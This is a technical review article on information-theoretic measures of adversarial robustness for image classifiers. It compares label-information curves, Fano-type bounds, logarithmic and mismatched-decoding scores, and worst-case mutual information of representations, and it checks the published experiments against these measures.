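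However, both networks fell to about the same minimum, since 2.50 − 0.50 and 2.75 − 0.75 are both 2.00. The network without weight decay fell further only because it started higher, having made fewer mistakes on undamaged images.

The attack also largely determines the minimum information. As predictions go from all right to all wrong, they pass a point where half of the images are classified as their assigned targets. If the different digits switch at about the same severity, the information at that point is 2.32 bits for equally common digits and at least 2.2 bits for a mix like SVHN's, and a network's other mistakes lower it slightly more. A classifier with perfect accuracy on undamaged images would start at 3.32 bits and lose a full bit. By this criterion, it would look less tolerant than either network in the experiment, no matter how strong an attack was needed to change its predictions.

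The rate at which the curve falls is a better criterion, because it depends on how much more distortion is needed to misclassify each additional image. But the accuracy curve also has a slope, and in the fixed-target case the formula above relates the two slopes.

### Fooling images and geometric faults

Showing that gradual information curves go with robustness requires some evidence of robustness besides the curves themselves. Galloway and colleagues used fooling images as that evidence, starting from noise with a tenth of the standard deviation of the training images. The images made for the network with weight decay showed recognisable digits, while those made for the other network were noisy, with only a few digits faintly visible.

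They then swapped the two sets. The network with weight decay gave the noisy-looking images a mean margin (the gap between the highest and second-highest scores) of only 28%, while the network without weight decay was fully confident about the images made for the other network. The test is sensible, and it suggests that weight decay led the network to rely on the shapes of the digits. But it is weak evidence for the curves, because with only two networks, any difference between them correlates equally well with robustness, including the lower accuracy on undamaged images.

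The reported trends were similar for rotations and smooth deformations. Weight decay gave the best results under ADef. Steering images towards the network's least likely class took larger deformations than causing a misclassification of any kind.

### A curve in place of a point

The claim that information curves improve on the error rate at one fixed budget combines two changes, which are measuring over a range of budgets instead of at one and measuring information instead of accuracy. Either change can be made without the other, and the paper's plots include accuracy curves next to the information curves.

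There is a strong case for the first change. The network without weight decay is four percentage points more accurate on undamaged images, but the network with weight decay tolerates more distortion under the ℓ∞ attack. A tester who picks a very small budget will therefore rank the network without weight decay higher, while one who picks a larger budget may rank it lower. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) gives a clearer example with two linear classifiers. One is highly accurate but loses its robustness at quite a small ℓ∞ budget, while the other is less accurate but stays robust up to a much larger one. A curve is needed to see that neither is better at every budget.

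The same research group had already made this argument eight months before the workshop, using accuracy alone. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. When attacks could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range (an ℓ∞ budget), a classifier from earlier work had an error rate of 99%. One with weight decay had an error rate of 59%, but it misclassified 4% of undamaged digits instead of 1.6%. A third classifier, trained on attacked images, had an error rate of about 29% under attack.

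Training on attacked images gives by far the best result on that single score. But when the researchers changed a few well-chosen pixels by unlimited amounts, the third classifier soon fell to chance accuracy, while the one with weight decay declined slowly under both kinds of fault. Plotting accuracy against severity for more than one kind of fault was enough to expose this problem. The researchers recommended measuring how accuracy "rolls off" under a variety of attacks, and suggested that users might choose the model with the largest area under all the curves.

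Other papers soon recommended accuracy curves too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to extend the curve until accuracy reaches 0%, partly to check that the attack works. Producing the curve need not take much computation. If an attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, a tester only has to sort the images by the size of the perturbation found and count how many needed one larger than each budget. For attacks that work within a fixed budget, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) searches for the smallest budget at which each image is misclassified by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

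Researchers were slower to change how they evaluated robustness. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences gave results for only one perturbation size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes the curve of accuracy against perturbation size as the main tool that should drive robustness evaluations. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) says the same curve shows gradual degradation, which Galloway and colleagues wanted to capture with information.

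### Bits in place of percentages

The argument for the second change is that accuracy discards the pattern of mistakes. In experiments by Galloway and colleagues, the network misclassified attacked 5s as 2s more often than as 1s or 7s. They concluded that the network places 5s closer to 2s than to the other digits, and observed that predictable mistakes keep label information high, while accuracy only counts them as errors. Their best evidence is the slow rise under the misclassification attack. That attack had no assigned target, so the pattern must come from the network, the images and the path of the attack.

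Mutual information doesn't show which digits a classifier confuses. A tester needs the confusion matrix for that, and can read the pattern directly from it. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) did this for six data sets without computing mutual information. On SVHN, attacks often made classifiers mistake 6s for 8s and 8s for 6s, and on all six data sets the confusions between pairs of classes went both ways.

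Such patterns can differ between models, which is the most promising reason to measure in bits. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with adversarial training and one without, trying to make them predict each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The success rates formed clear blocks, especially for the adversarially trained network. Changing a prediction from one animal to another was much easier than changing it from an animal to a vehicle.

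Such blocks could make a noticeable difference to label information. Suppose a network is right half the time when it predicts an animal. If the true classes behind its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine other classes, each mistake leaves log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty about the true class. If they are spread evenly over only the five other animals, each mistake leaves log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so an animal prediction carries about 0.4 bits more information on average at the same accuracy. Testing whether information curves separate models that accuracy curves cannot would require two networks with equal accuracy under the same attack. The 2018 experiments compared networks with different accuracies, and the differences in information at equal accuracy emphasised in that work were between attack objectives.

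Moreover, none of the three attack objectives is designed to minimise information. Adversarial accuracy never rises as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. For the same reason, information would never rise under an attacker who minimised it. Information recovers under the fixed-target and all-targets attacks because the experiment keeps strengthening the attack after information has reached its lowest point. In the all-targets case, an attacker minimising information would stop at 10% accuracy, where none is left.

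*Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020) studies attackers who minimise mutual information directly. In one example, a hidden label and an observed signal each take the value 0 or 1, and both are 0 in 94% of cases. Nearly all the information comes from the remaining 6%, and a distortion of about 0.05 is enough to erase it. An information curve measured under an attack with another goal may therefore overstate how much information would survive an attack designed to minimise it.

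Most of the 2018 proposal's advantage over a score at one fixed budget therefore comes from using a curve. It remains a reasonable conjecture that measuring information adds something to an accuracy curve when models' mistakes follow different patterns.

### Later evidence

The evidence for information curves is narrow. It comes from two versions of one small network on one data set, and neither version had adversarial training, the best-established defence at the time. Both also had much lower ordinary accuracy than the best published result. The network with weight decay averaged 90.4% on SVHN over five training runs, compared with 98.7%. No one appears to have published a replication.

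The finding that weight decay improves robustness has held up better, and later papers support it with accuracy measurements. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that models with nearly the same accuracy on undamaged images can differ in robustness depending on the weight-decay setting. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. With weight decay, accuracy under attack rose from 53.2% to 87.9%, and accuracy on undamaged digits fell from 98.2% to 97.6%.

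That paper was mainly about batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and variance for each batch of images. On SVHN, the technique raised ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but cut accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 22.0% to 1.6%. The researchers measured robustness in these comparisons by accuracy at fixed budgets, a convention that three of them had criticised five months earlier. Information appeared only in a side experiment, which estimated how much a network's output reveals about the whole input rather than about the label. For this estimate they did account for small-sample error, which was ±0.32 bits. Contrary to their initial hypothesis, the estimate was low for some networks with poor robustness.

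Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, again measured information about the input, this time to bound the gap between training and test accuracy. They compared the bound with robustness at one noise level and one attack size per data set. Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, the bound ranked 56% to 71% of network pairs in the same order as the accuracy gap under attack, depending on the data set, compared with 50% expected by chance.

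*Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) included adversarially trained models, which the 2018 experiments lacked. These models extracted less information from their inputs than normally trained ones, and they favoured shape over texture. Because greater robustness accompanied less information about the input, it is important to specify what the measured information is about.

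## Where label information and accuracy disagree

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ widely in label information, and a classifier that is always wrong can have more of it than one that is nearly always right. The table below gives values for ten equally common digits. The last column is the accuracy of an observer who sees only the classifier's predictions, knows how often it predicts each digit for each true digit, and guesses the most probable true digit.

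| What the classifier does | Accuracy | Label information (bits) | Observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong digits | 90% | 2.54 | 90% |
| Reads every 7 as a 1 and all else correctly | 90% | 3.12 | 90% |
| Swaps 1s and 7s and reads all else correctly | 80% | 3.32 | 100% |
| Spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong digits | 50% | 0.74 | 50% |
| Makes every mistake in favour of the next digit | 50% | 2.32 | 50% |
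| Reads every image as the next digit | 0% | 3.32 | 100% |
| Always gives the same answer | 10% | 0 | 10% |

The two classifiers with 50% accuracy are equally useful to someone who must name one digit, but one rules out more digits than the other. If a classifier's mistakes are always the digit after the true one, a prediction of "3" means the true digit is 2 or 3, whereas evenly spread mistakes leave all ten digits possible.

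### The limits that each quantity sets for the other

Accuracy sets a minimum for label information. According to Fano's inequality, an error rate e among m classes leaves an uncertainty of at most

H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(m − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a chance of e against 1 − e. Evenly spread mistakes reach this limit, so with ten equal classes and 90% accuracy the information can't be lower than 2.54 bits. The inequality applies to the label that the classifier outputs and to any other guess based on it.

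The limit in the other direction concerns only the best guess. Let P be the observer's error rate, which is the lowest that anyone can achieve from the prediction alone. Then

P ≤ H(Y|T)/2.

This is the Hellman–Raviv bound. It is also the first segment of Kovalevskij's piecewise linear bound, which is tighter where P exceeds one half.

The bound follows from an inequality that holds for each prediction. If the most likely true class has probability p, the observer errs with probability 1 − p. When p is at least one half, the entropy of the true class is at least h(p), which is at least 2(1 − p). When p is below one half, no class has a probability above p, so the entropy is at least log₂(1/p), which is more than 2(1 − p). Averaging over all predictions gives the bound.

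Suppose we know only that a classifier's predictions carry 2.54 bits about ten equally common digits. That leaves 0.79 bits of uncertainty, so the observer's error rate lies between 10% and 39%. If we instead know that the observer's error rate is 10%, the information can be anything from 2.54 to 3.12 bits. The first two rows of the table show the extremes for this 10% error rate, and the two rows with 50% accuracy show the extremes for an error rate of 50%.

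The second bound doesn't apply to the label that the classifier gives. For example, a classifier that reads every image as the next digit is always wrong, but an observer can work out the true digit from its label, so no uncertainty remains. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, treat the observer's and the classifier's error rates separately for two classes. If 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, the observer's error rate is between 10% and 23%, but the classifier's can be as high as 90%. They also derive a tighter bound for classifiers with only two possible outputs. When the classes are equally common, this bound lowers the observer's maximum error rate from 23% to 13%. Rates between 13% and 23% require a third output, such as "cannot tell".

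Because the bounds are so loose, more information does not guarantee better decisions, even for the observer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) use mutual information to stand in for the best achievable accuracy and expect the two to rise together almost always. In *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions*, Carrara and Ernst (2023) suspect that exceptions are uncommon but see no way to prove it.

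It is easy to construct input faults that label information and accuracy rank in opposite orders. Suppose that the photographs show only 1s and 7s, equally often. One fault blanks half of the photographs and leaves the others clear. Another blurs every photograph so that the best guess is right 80% of the time. The blanked set carries 0.50 bits of label information per photograph and allows 75% accuracy, whereas the blurred set carries 0.28 bits and allows 80%. Blanking therefore preserves more information but reduces accuracy more. A tester should expect such conflicts when comparing faults that ruin a few inputs with faults that slightly damage all of them.

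### Renaming the outputs

The main objection to label information as a measure of robustness is that it does not change when the predicted labels are renamed. Renaming them only reorders the columns of the confusion matrix, and mutual information is a sum over the cells in any order. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) rejects all measures of association, including mutual information, for this reason. With two classes, perfect classification and perfect misclassification both receive the highest possible value.

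Hu, He and Yuan (2011) prove in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* that a normalised information of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for perfect classification. Normalised information is mutual information divided by an entropy so that it runs from 0 to 1. A value of 1 is not sufficient because the classifier may have swapped its labels, as it did under the fixed-target attack on house numbers.

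The property is useful where names are arbitrary. A program that sorts unlabelled photographs of digits into ten groups cannot determine which group to call "7", so a fair comparison with the true digits has to ignore the names. *Mutual information and the encoding of contingency tables* (2024) develops a measure for comparing two such groupings, which equals 1 only when they are identical except for the names. A classifier trained on labelled digits, however, has learned the names, and whatever acts on its output relies on them.

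Anyone who knows about a consistent swap can easily undo it. But to correct for an attack, the user would need to know which attack is under way, and the attacker can switch to a different one.

Suppose an attacker shifts every predicted digit by one place on the first day, by two on the second, and so on for nine days. On each day, accuracy is zero and the label information is 3.32 bits. If the tester combines the nine days into one confusion matrix, accuracy is still zero, but the information falls to 0.15 bits because every true digit leads equally often to each wrong prediction. The information therefore depends on whether the person using the predictions knows which day each one came from.

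### More correct answers and less information

Hu and colleagues also prove that a classifier can give more correct answers without its predictions carrying more information. One of their examples has 95 cases of one class and 5 of the other, such as healthy and ill people. The classifier labels 38 of the healthy people and 2 of the ill people "ill". It is right 59 times out of 100, but its predictions carry no information because it labels 40% of each group "ill". The table shows what happens when the number of ill people labelled "ill" changes and the healthy people's labels stay the same.

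| Ill people labelled "ill" | Correct answers out of 100 | Label information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 57 | 0.036 |
| 2 of 5 | 59 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 62 | 0.063 |

The classifier that finds none of the ill people carries more information than the one that finds two, because anyone it labels "ill" is certain to be healthy.

With two classes, an additional correct answer can reduce label information only when a label has become misleading. As long as the classifier gives the label "ill" to a larger share of ill patients than healthy ones, every additional correct answer adds information. Most working classifiers meet this condition on undamaged inputs, so the effect is a minor concern there. Attacks are designed to make labels misleading, and under attack the effect can appear in any information curve.

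Errors in the test labels can reverse which of two classifiers has more label information. In an example from *L_DMI* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2019), the predictions of two classifiers carry 0.0349 and 0.0323 bits about the true class. After an annotator mislabels 20% of one class and 40% of the other, the first classifier's predictions carry 0.00463 bits about the annotator's labels, and the second's carry 0.00466.

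The reversed gap is far too small to detect on an ordinary test set, so the example proves only that noisy labels can change the ranking. It doesn't support using accuracy instead, because the accuracy ranking also reverses, from 40% versus 30% on the true labels to 46% versus 48% on the annotator's.

Xu and colleagues use a substitute called DMI, which one of them had introduced earlier for a different purpose. It is the absolute value of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. If the labelling errors depend only on the true class, they multiply every classifier's DMI by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the example, values of 0.05 and 0.04 become 0.020 and 0.016.

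DMI still does not depend on the names of the classes, since reordering the columns can change only the sign of a determinant. It is zero, its lowest possible value, whenever a classifier never predicts one of the classes. A classifier that labels every 7 as a 1 therefore has a DMI of zero, despite an accuracy of 90% and 3.12 bits of label information. Xu and colleagues build a training loss from DMI, but they first train the network with cross-entropy, which matches each output to the correct class.

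### Classifiers that accuracy cannot separate

The best argument for measuring information comes from comparing classifiers with equal error rates. Hu and colleagues discuss an example by David MacKay in which two classifiers each process 90 negative and 10 positive cases and can leave cases unclassified.

| | Answers "negative" | Answers "positive" | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, 90 negative cases | 74 | 6 | 10 |
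| First classifier, 10 positive cases | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Second classifier, 90 negative cases | 78 | 6 | 6 |
| Second classifier, 10 positive cases | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two classifiers each get 83 of 100 cases right, get 6 wrong and abstain on 11. MacKay suggested ranking such classifiers by mutual information, which is 0.275 bits for the first and 0.250 for the second. The second classifier's "positive" outputs and its abstentions each cover six negative and five positive cases, so knowing which of the two it gave doesn't help the user predict the true label. With the first classifier, 60% of the cases it labels "positive" are positive, compared with 9% of those on which it abstains.

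Hu and colleagues agree with this ranking because the first classifier identifies nine of the ten rare cases and the second only five. But a clinic that must not miss any positive case would examine everyone the classifier has not labelled negative. It would find all ten cases with either classifier, but would need 26 examinations with the first and 22 with the second. The second is therefore better for this clinic, even though its output carries less information.

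Information measures weight errors according to how common each class is. In a test with 90 healthy and 10 ill people, Hu and colleagues compare a classifier whose only error is a missed illness with one whose only error is a false alarm. Both are 99% accurate, but normalised information is 0.831 for the first and 0.897 for the second. This weighting is sensible for the medical test, but in a mailbox where a tenth of the messages are spam, it treats a missed spam message as worse than a genuine message lost in the spam folder. Hu and colleagues call such measures objective because users set no parameters, but a user who knows how harmful each error is should weight the errors by that harm instead.

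Label information has a clearer advantage over accuracy when the test labels are biased. Xu and colleagues consider medical images of which 10% show malignant tissue, labelled by a careless annotator who marks 90% of the malignant ones as benign. A program that always answers "benign" agrees with 99% of these labels, while a perfect classifier agrees with only 91%. The perfect classifier therefore has lower measured accuracy, but its label information is higher, at 0.034 bits compared with zero for the program.

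### Abstaining and guessing

In the example of the faulty camera, abstaining lowered accuracy and raised label information. In the simplest case of this conflict, the true class is a fair coin toss and a fault erases the input half the time. A classifier that abstains whenever the input is missing is right 50% of the time, and its outputs carry 0.5 bits of information about the class. One that guesses instead is right 75% of the time, but its predictions carry only 1 − h(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits.

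Label information ranks the two classifiers better than accuracy does if the user can process the output further. A user who receives "cannot tell" can toss a coin, as the guessing classifier does. But a user of the guessing classifier can't recover the abstentions, because its output doesn't show which answers were guesses. The abstaining classifier is therefore at least as useful to every such user, however harmful each kind of error is.

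If a machine acts directly on the classifier's answer, the penalty for abstaining matters. In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, Hu (2011) describes Chow's rule for when to answer. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for abstaining, the classifier should answer only if the most probable class has a probability above 1 − c. For an erased coin toss, it should abstain if c is below one half and guess if c is above it.

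The limit changes when the two kinds of error carry different penalties. If the penalty is 10 for a missed illness and 1 for a false alarm, abstaining can reduce the expected penalty only if its own penalty is below 10 × 1/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.91. Hu notes that people rarely know the penalty for abstaining, and recommends classifiers that maximise mutual information because they balance errors and abstentions without needing that value.

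Abstentions can also inflate label information. In another example by Hu and colleagues, a classifier labels 90 healthy people and 9 of 10 ill people correctly and abstains on the last ill person. Its normalised information is 1, the same as for a perfect classifier, because it abstains only on an ill person, so an abstention identifies illness as reliably as the label "ill" does. One of the 24 measures they compare leaves abstentions out of the sum and gives this classifier 0.929. That measure best matched their intended rankings of errors and abstentions, although none of the 24 met all their requirements. Leaving out the abstentions in MacKay's example reduces the second classifier's information from 0.250 to 0.184 bits and hardly changes the first one's.

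### Scores with fixed labels

Leaving out abstentions fixes the meaning of only one output. To count a swap of 1s and 7s as a failure, a measure must fix the meaning of every output. Two established methods do this and still give a result in bits.

The simpler one is the logarithmic score. The classifier reports a probability q for every class, and the score is the average of log₂ q for the true class. It is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. Adding the entropy of the true class puts it on the same scale as label information:

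L = H(Y) + average of log₂ q(Y).

L equals the information that the reported probabilities carry about the true class, minus a penalty for probabilities that don't match the actual frequencies.

Take the classifier with 90% accuracy and evenly spread mistakes, and let it report 0.9 for the predicted digit and 0.011 for each of the others. On undamaged images L is 2.54 bits, the same as the label information. If a fault reduces accuracy to a and the reported probabilities stay as they were, then

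L = 3.17 × (2a − 1).

L is zero at 50% accuracy and −3.17 bits at 0%, whichever wrong digits the classifier predicts. A consistent swap no longer helps.

The logarithmic score also works well for classifiers that can abstain. For the coin toss, a classifier that reports even odds whenever the input is missing scores 0.5 bits. One that guesses and reports 75% confidence in every answer scores 0.19 bits, as before. If it guesses and reports 100% confidence, a single wrong guess makes its score minus infinity.

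Because of this sensitivity to confidence, a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, and the result depends on how the network scales its outputs. Suppose the true digit is 1 in the photograph with scores of 0.70 for "7" and 0.25 for "1". The loss is then 2 bits. Doubling the network's raw scores doesn't change any prediction but increases this loss to about 3.1 bits.

The score is also vulnerable to biased labels. Xu and colleagues trained a network with cross-entropy to tell bags from clothes, using nine images of clothes for every image of a bag. When they relabelled more than half of the bags as clothes, the network classified every image as clothes. A network trained with DMI on the same labels still performed well.

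The other method comes from the theory of mismatched decoding, which studies a receiver whose rule for interpreting signals doesn't fit the channel. Here the true class Y is the message and the prediction T is the signal. The receiver's rule gives a weight w(y,t) to each class y on seeing the prediction t, and it stays the same when a fault changes how the classifier behaves. The generalised mutual information is

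G = max_{s≥0} average of log₂ [ w(Y,T)^s / Σ_y p(y) w(y,T)^s ].

The exponent s adjusts the receiver's confidence to the severity of the fault. It cannot change the receiver's ranking of the classes, so the receiver cannot correct for a fault that swaps them. G never exceeds the label information, and equals it when the weights are the actual probabilities of each prediction given each true class.

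The simplest rule takes every prediction at face value, with one weight for the class it names and a lower, equal weight for all the others. Let u be the ratio of the two weights after raising both to the power s. For ten equally common digits and accuracy a, the average in the formula is

a log₂ u − log₂((u + 9)/10).

It is largest at u = 9a/(1 − a). Since s cannot be negative, u cannot fall below 1, the value at which the receiver ignores the prediction. Hence

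G = log₂ 10 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 9 for a ≥ 10%, and G = 0 for lower accuracy.

Under this rule, both classifiers with 90% accuracy get 2.54 bits, and both with 50% accuracy get 0.74. The classifier that swaps 1s and 7s falls from 3.32 bits to 1.97, and the one that reads every image as the next digit falls from 3.32 to zero. Fixing the labels this way makes G a function of accuracy alone, so it adds no information about the pattern of mistakes. It also gives the same score to a classifier that is always wrong and one that always gives the same answer.

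A more detailed rule can preserve some of the pattern. A tester could take the weights from the confusion matrix for undamaged images, so that a receiver who sees "1" also gives some weight to 7 if the classifier often confuses the two. Faults that only make existing confusions more frequent would then lower G less than faults that create new ones. The result depends on the rule, so testers would have to agree on one before comparing models.

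The receiver can also use the classifier's reported probabilities as weights. With equally common classes, raising them to the power s has the same effect as multiplying all the raw scores by s, so doubling a network's raw scores changes the logarithmic score but not G. But the formula for G assumes that the receiver's confidence is already adjusted for the known severity of the fault. If the receiver stays as confident as it was on undamaged images, the logarithmic score is more realistic.

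## Worst-case mutual information between input and representation

Label information and its fixed-label variants depend on labelled test images and on the attack the tester runs. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) defines a measure that needs no labels and covers every allowed attack. It applies to the representation, the vector of numbers that a network computes from an image before it decides on a class. The measure is the amount of information this vector still carries about the image after an attacker has moved every image by a bounded distance.

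### Representation vulnerability

Let X be a random input and g the function that turns it into a representation. An attacker may replace each input with any other input at a distance of at most ε, which turns X into a shifted input X′. (Formally, the distribution of X′ lies within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε from that of X, meaning that one can match the two distributions so that no input travels further than ε.) The representation vulnerability is the largest loss of information that such a shift can cause:

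RV = max over X′ of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ].

The worst-case mutual information is I(X; g(X)) − RV. The distance can be any norm, so a tester can use the same threat model as for adversarial accuracy. Multiplying the representation by a constant changes neither RV nor the worst-case mutual information. Zhu and colleagues chose this definition partly because, under an earlier one, a designer could make any representation look more robust by dividing it by a large number.

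Suppose each input is a single number. Two equally common classes have normal distributions centred at +2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the representation is the sign of the input. Since the input determines the sign, their mutual information equals the entropy of the sign, which is 1 bit. An attacker with a budget of ε = 1 minimises this information by pushing every input left by 1. Inputs between 0 and 1 then become negative, and the share of plus signs falls from 50% to 42%. This leaves 0.982 bits, so the vulnerability is only 0.018 bits.

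An attacker who wants to cause errors instead pushes each input towards the other class. Accuracy then falls from 97.7% to 84.1%, but both signs remain equally common, so the information stays at 1 bit. With a budget of 2, this attack lowers accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, while the worst-case information is still 0.81 bits.

For two normally distributed classes like these, Zhu and colleagues relate the vulnerability to the adversarial gap G, the difference between the ordinary and adversarial accuracy of the best classifier that uses the representation. In bits, and with h again standing for the entropy of a two-way chance,

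1 − h(½ − G/2) ≤ RV ≤ 1 − h(½ − G).

The printed theorem gives the two limits in the opposite order. In the example with a budget of 1, G is 0.136 and the limits are 0.013 and 0.054 bits. Low vulnerability guarantees a small gap in this model. But for small gaps, vulnerability is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a tester would have to measure vulnerability to within a few thousandths of a bit to learn much about accuracy.

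### From information to a cap on accuracy

Theorem 3.4 covers any data with m equally common classes. If W is the worst-case mutual information in nats, every classifier that decides from the representation has an adversarial accuracy of at most

(W + ln 2) / ln m.

The proof first shows that a classifier's error rate under attack equals its highest error rate over all shifted inputs X′, because an attack that picks a new position for every input produces a shifted input, and every shifted input comes from some attack. For any one shift, Fano's inequality then sets a minimum error rate that depends on how much information the prediction carries about the label. Even when the attacker uses the label, that information cannot exceed what the representation carries about X′, because the representation is computed from X′ alone. The resulting bound applies to every shift, including the one that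 leaves the representation with the least information about X′.

Among the networks that Zhu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained DenseNet had the highest estimated worst-case information, 1.08 nats. With ten classes, its adversarial accuracy can be at most

(1.08 + 0.693) / 2.303 = 77.0%.

If the representation carried no information, the formula would give an accuracy cap of 0.693/2.303 = 30%, although a classifier without information can only guess and gets 10% right. The cap is too high because the proof uses a simplified form of Fano's inequality, which replaces h(e) with its largest possible value, ln 2, and ln(m − 1) with ln m. The exact form gives 10% for zero information and about 71.5% for 1.08 nats. The simplified cap reaches 100% at 1.61 nats, so it doesn't limit accuracy from there on.

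### Results on image classifiers

Zhu and colleagues measured the vulnerability of the logit layer, which holds a network's raw class scores. They compared several network designs on CIFAR-10, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training at budgets of 2/255 or 8/255. Networks with lower vulnerability generally had a smaller adversarial gap. But training affects both quantities, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between the three kinds of training. A more informative test would be whether vulnerability predicts the gap among networks trained in the same way.

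For the networks with ordinary training, the estimated worst-case information and the adversarial accuracy were both close to zero, and the upper bound on adversarial accuracy was around 30%. The robust networks had an adversarial accuracy of around 50% and a bound of about 75%. Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight, but a 25-point gap is too wide to rank most published defences.

They also used worst-case information as a training goal. They trained a small encoder, without labels, to produce a 64-number representation whose information about the image stayed as high as possible under attack. They then trained a two-layer classifier on top, using labels and adversarial training. For comparison, they did the same with an encoder trained to maximise ordinary mutual information. They also trained a whole network adversarially with labels. The table gives the adversarial accuracy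 of each.

| Data set | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary information | Worst-case information | Labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 15.1% | 31.5% | 40.5% |
| SVHN | 4/255 | 19.6% | 40.2% | 65.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 0.1 | 15.0% | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 95.7% |

The encoder trained for worst-case information did much better than the ordinary one on all four data sets. On SVHN, the classifier on the ordinary representation scored 19.59% both with and without an attack, which suggests that it gave every image the same answer. The improvement is real, but it is measured against a representation on which robust training had failed. All the attacks used PGD with only seven to ten steps, and stronger attacks would probably lower the scores.

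The CIFAR-10 encoder also raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier on unaltered images, from 58.8% with the ordinary representation to 62.5%. There was no such gain on MNIST.

### Necessary but not sufficient

According to the theorem, a network can't be robust if its worst-case information is low. But high worst-case information doesn't guarantee robustness, because the information may be about something other than the label.

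Suppose that every photograph shows one of ten digits on one of 16 background colours, that all combinations are equally common, and that no allowed perturbation changes how the digit or the colour is read. A representation that records only the colour has a worst-case information of ln 16 = 2.77 nats, and one that records only the digit has ln 10 = 2.30 nats. The measure therefore ranks the colour representation higher, even though no classifier can get more than 10% of the digits right from it, while the digit representation allows 100%.

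Even information that is entirely about the label may not be enough for high adversarial accuracy. Suppose the representation is the digit itself, and an attacker can turn any digit into the next one, with 9 turning into 0. To destroy as much information as possible, the attacker merges the digits in pairs, turning 0 into 1, 2 into 3 and so on. Five equally common values remain, and they carry ln 5 = 1.61 nats, so the theorem's cap is 100%. But a classifier can be robust on the digit 2 only if it answers "2" whether it receives a 2 or a 3, and then it can't be robust on 3. The same applies to every pair of consecutive digits, including 9 and 0, so the classifier can be robust on at most five of the ten digits, and the best possible adversarial accuracy is 50%.

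Later work has sometimes treated the necessary condition as a sufficient one. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) restate the theorem in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* and conclude that lower vulnerability means better robustness. However, lowering a lower bound on the error rate does not lower the error rate. For example, a representation that gives every image the same vector has zero vulnerability but is useless. Their training method avoids this by also maximising the information that the representation carries about unaltered images, and it can include a term for predicting the label when the task is known.

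Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues use the same method to aim for representations from which nobody can infer a private attribute such as gender. They minimise the information about that attribute and maximise the rest. They also derive a trade-off between robustness and privacy. A representation that robustly preserved everything about its input would preserve the private attribute too.

### Estimating the information

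Applying the theorem to a real network requires knowing its worst-case information. For most networks, the true value is so large that the cap is useless. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers networks that add no randomness and use strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. If the inputs vary continuously, the information between the input and any layer is infinite. If they come from a finite set, it equals the entropy of the input for almost any choice of weights, because two different inputs practically never produce the same representation. The paper notes that Amjad and Geiger (2018) had already observed this.

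For 10,000 different test images, all equally likely, the true value is ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, and the cap is 430%. An attack can't reduce the information unless it makes two of the images identical, which small perturbations can do only for near-duplicates. Otherwise, the vulnerability is zero for both fragile and robust networks. This happens because mutual information doesn't change under any invertible transformation of the representation. That property makes the measure independent of scale, but it also means that a difference in the tenth decimal place counts as much as a large one.

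Estimates are finite and vary between networks because estimation methods discard very fine differences. The simplest method, binning, rounds every number in the representation before computing the information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the result depends strongly on bin size. Goldfeld and colleagues show this for 4,096 inputs, where the estimates approach ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats as the bins shrink. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), binned estimates miss the true value but measure how tightly the representations cluster, which may be useful to know about a network but is not the subject of Theorem 3.4.

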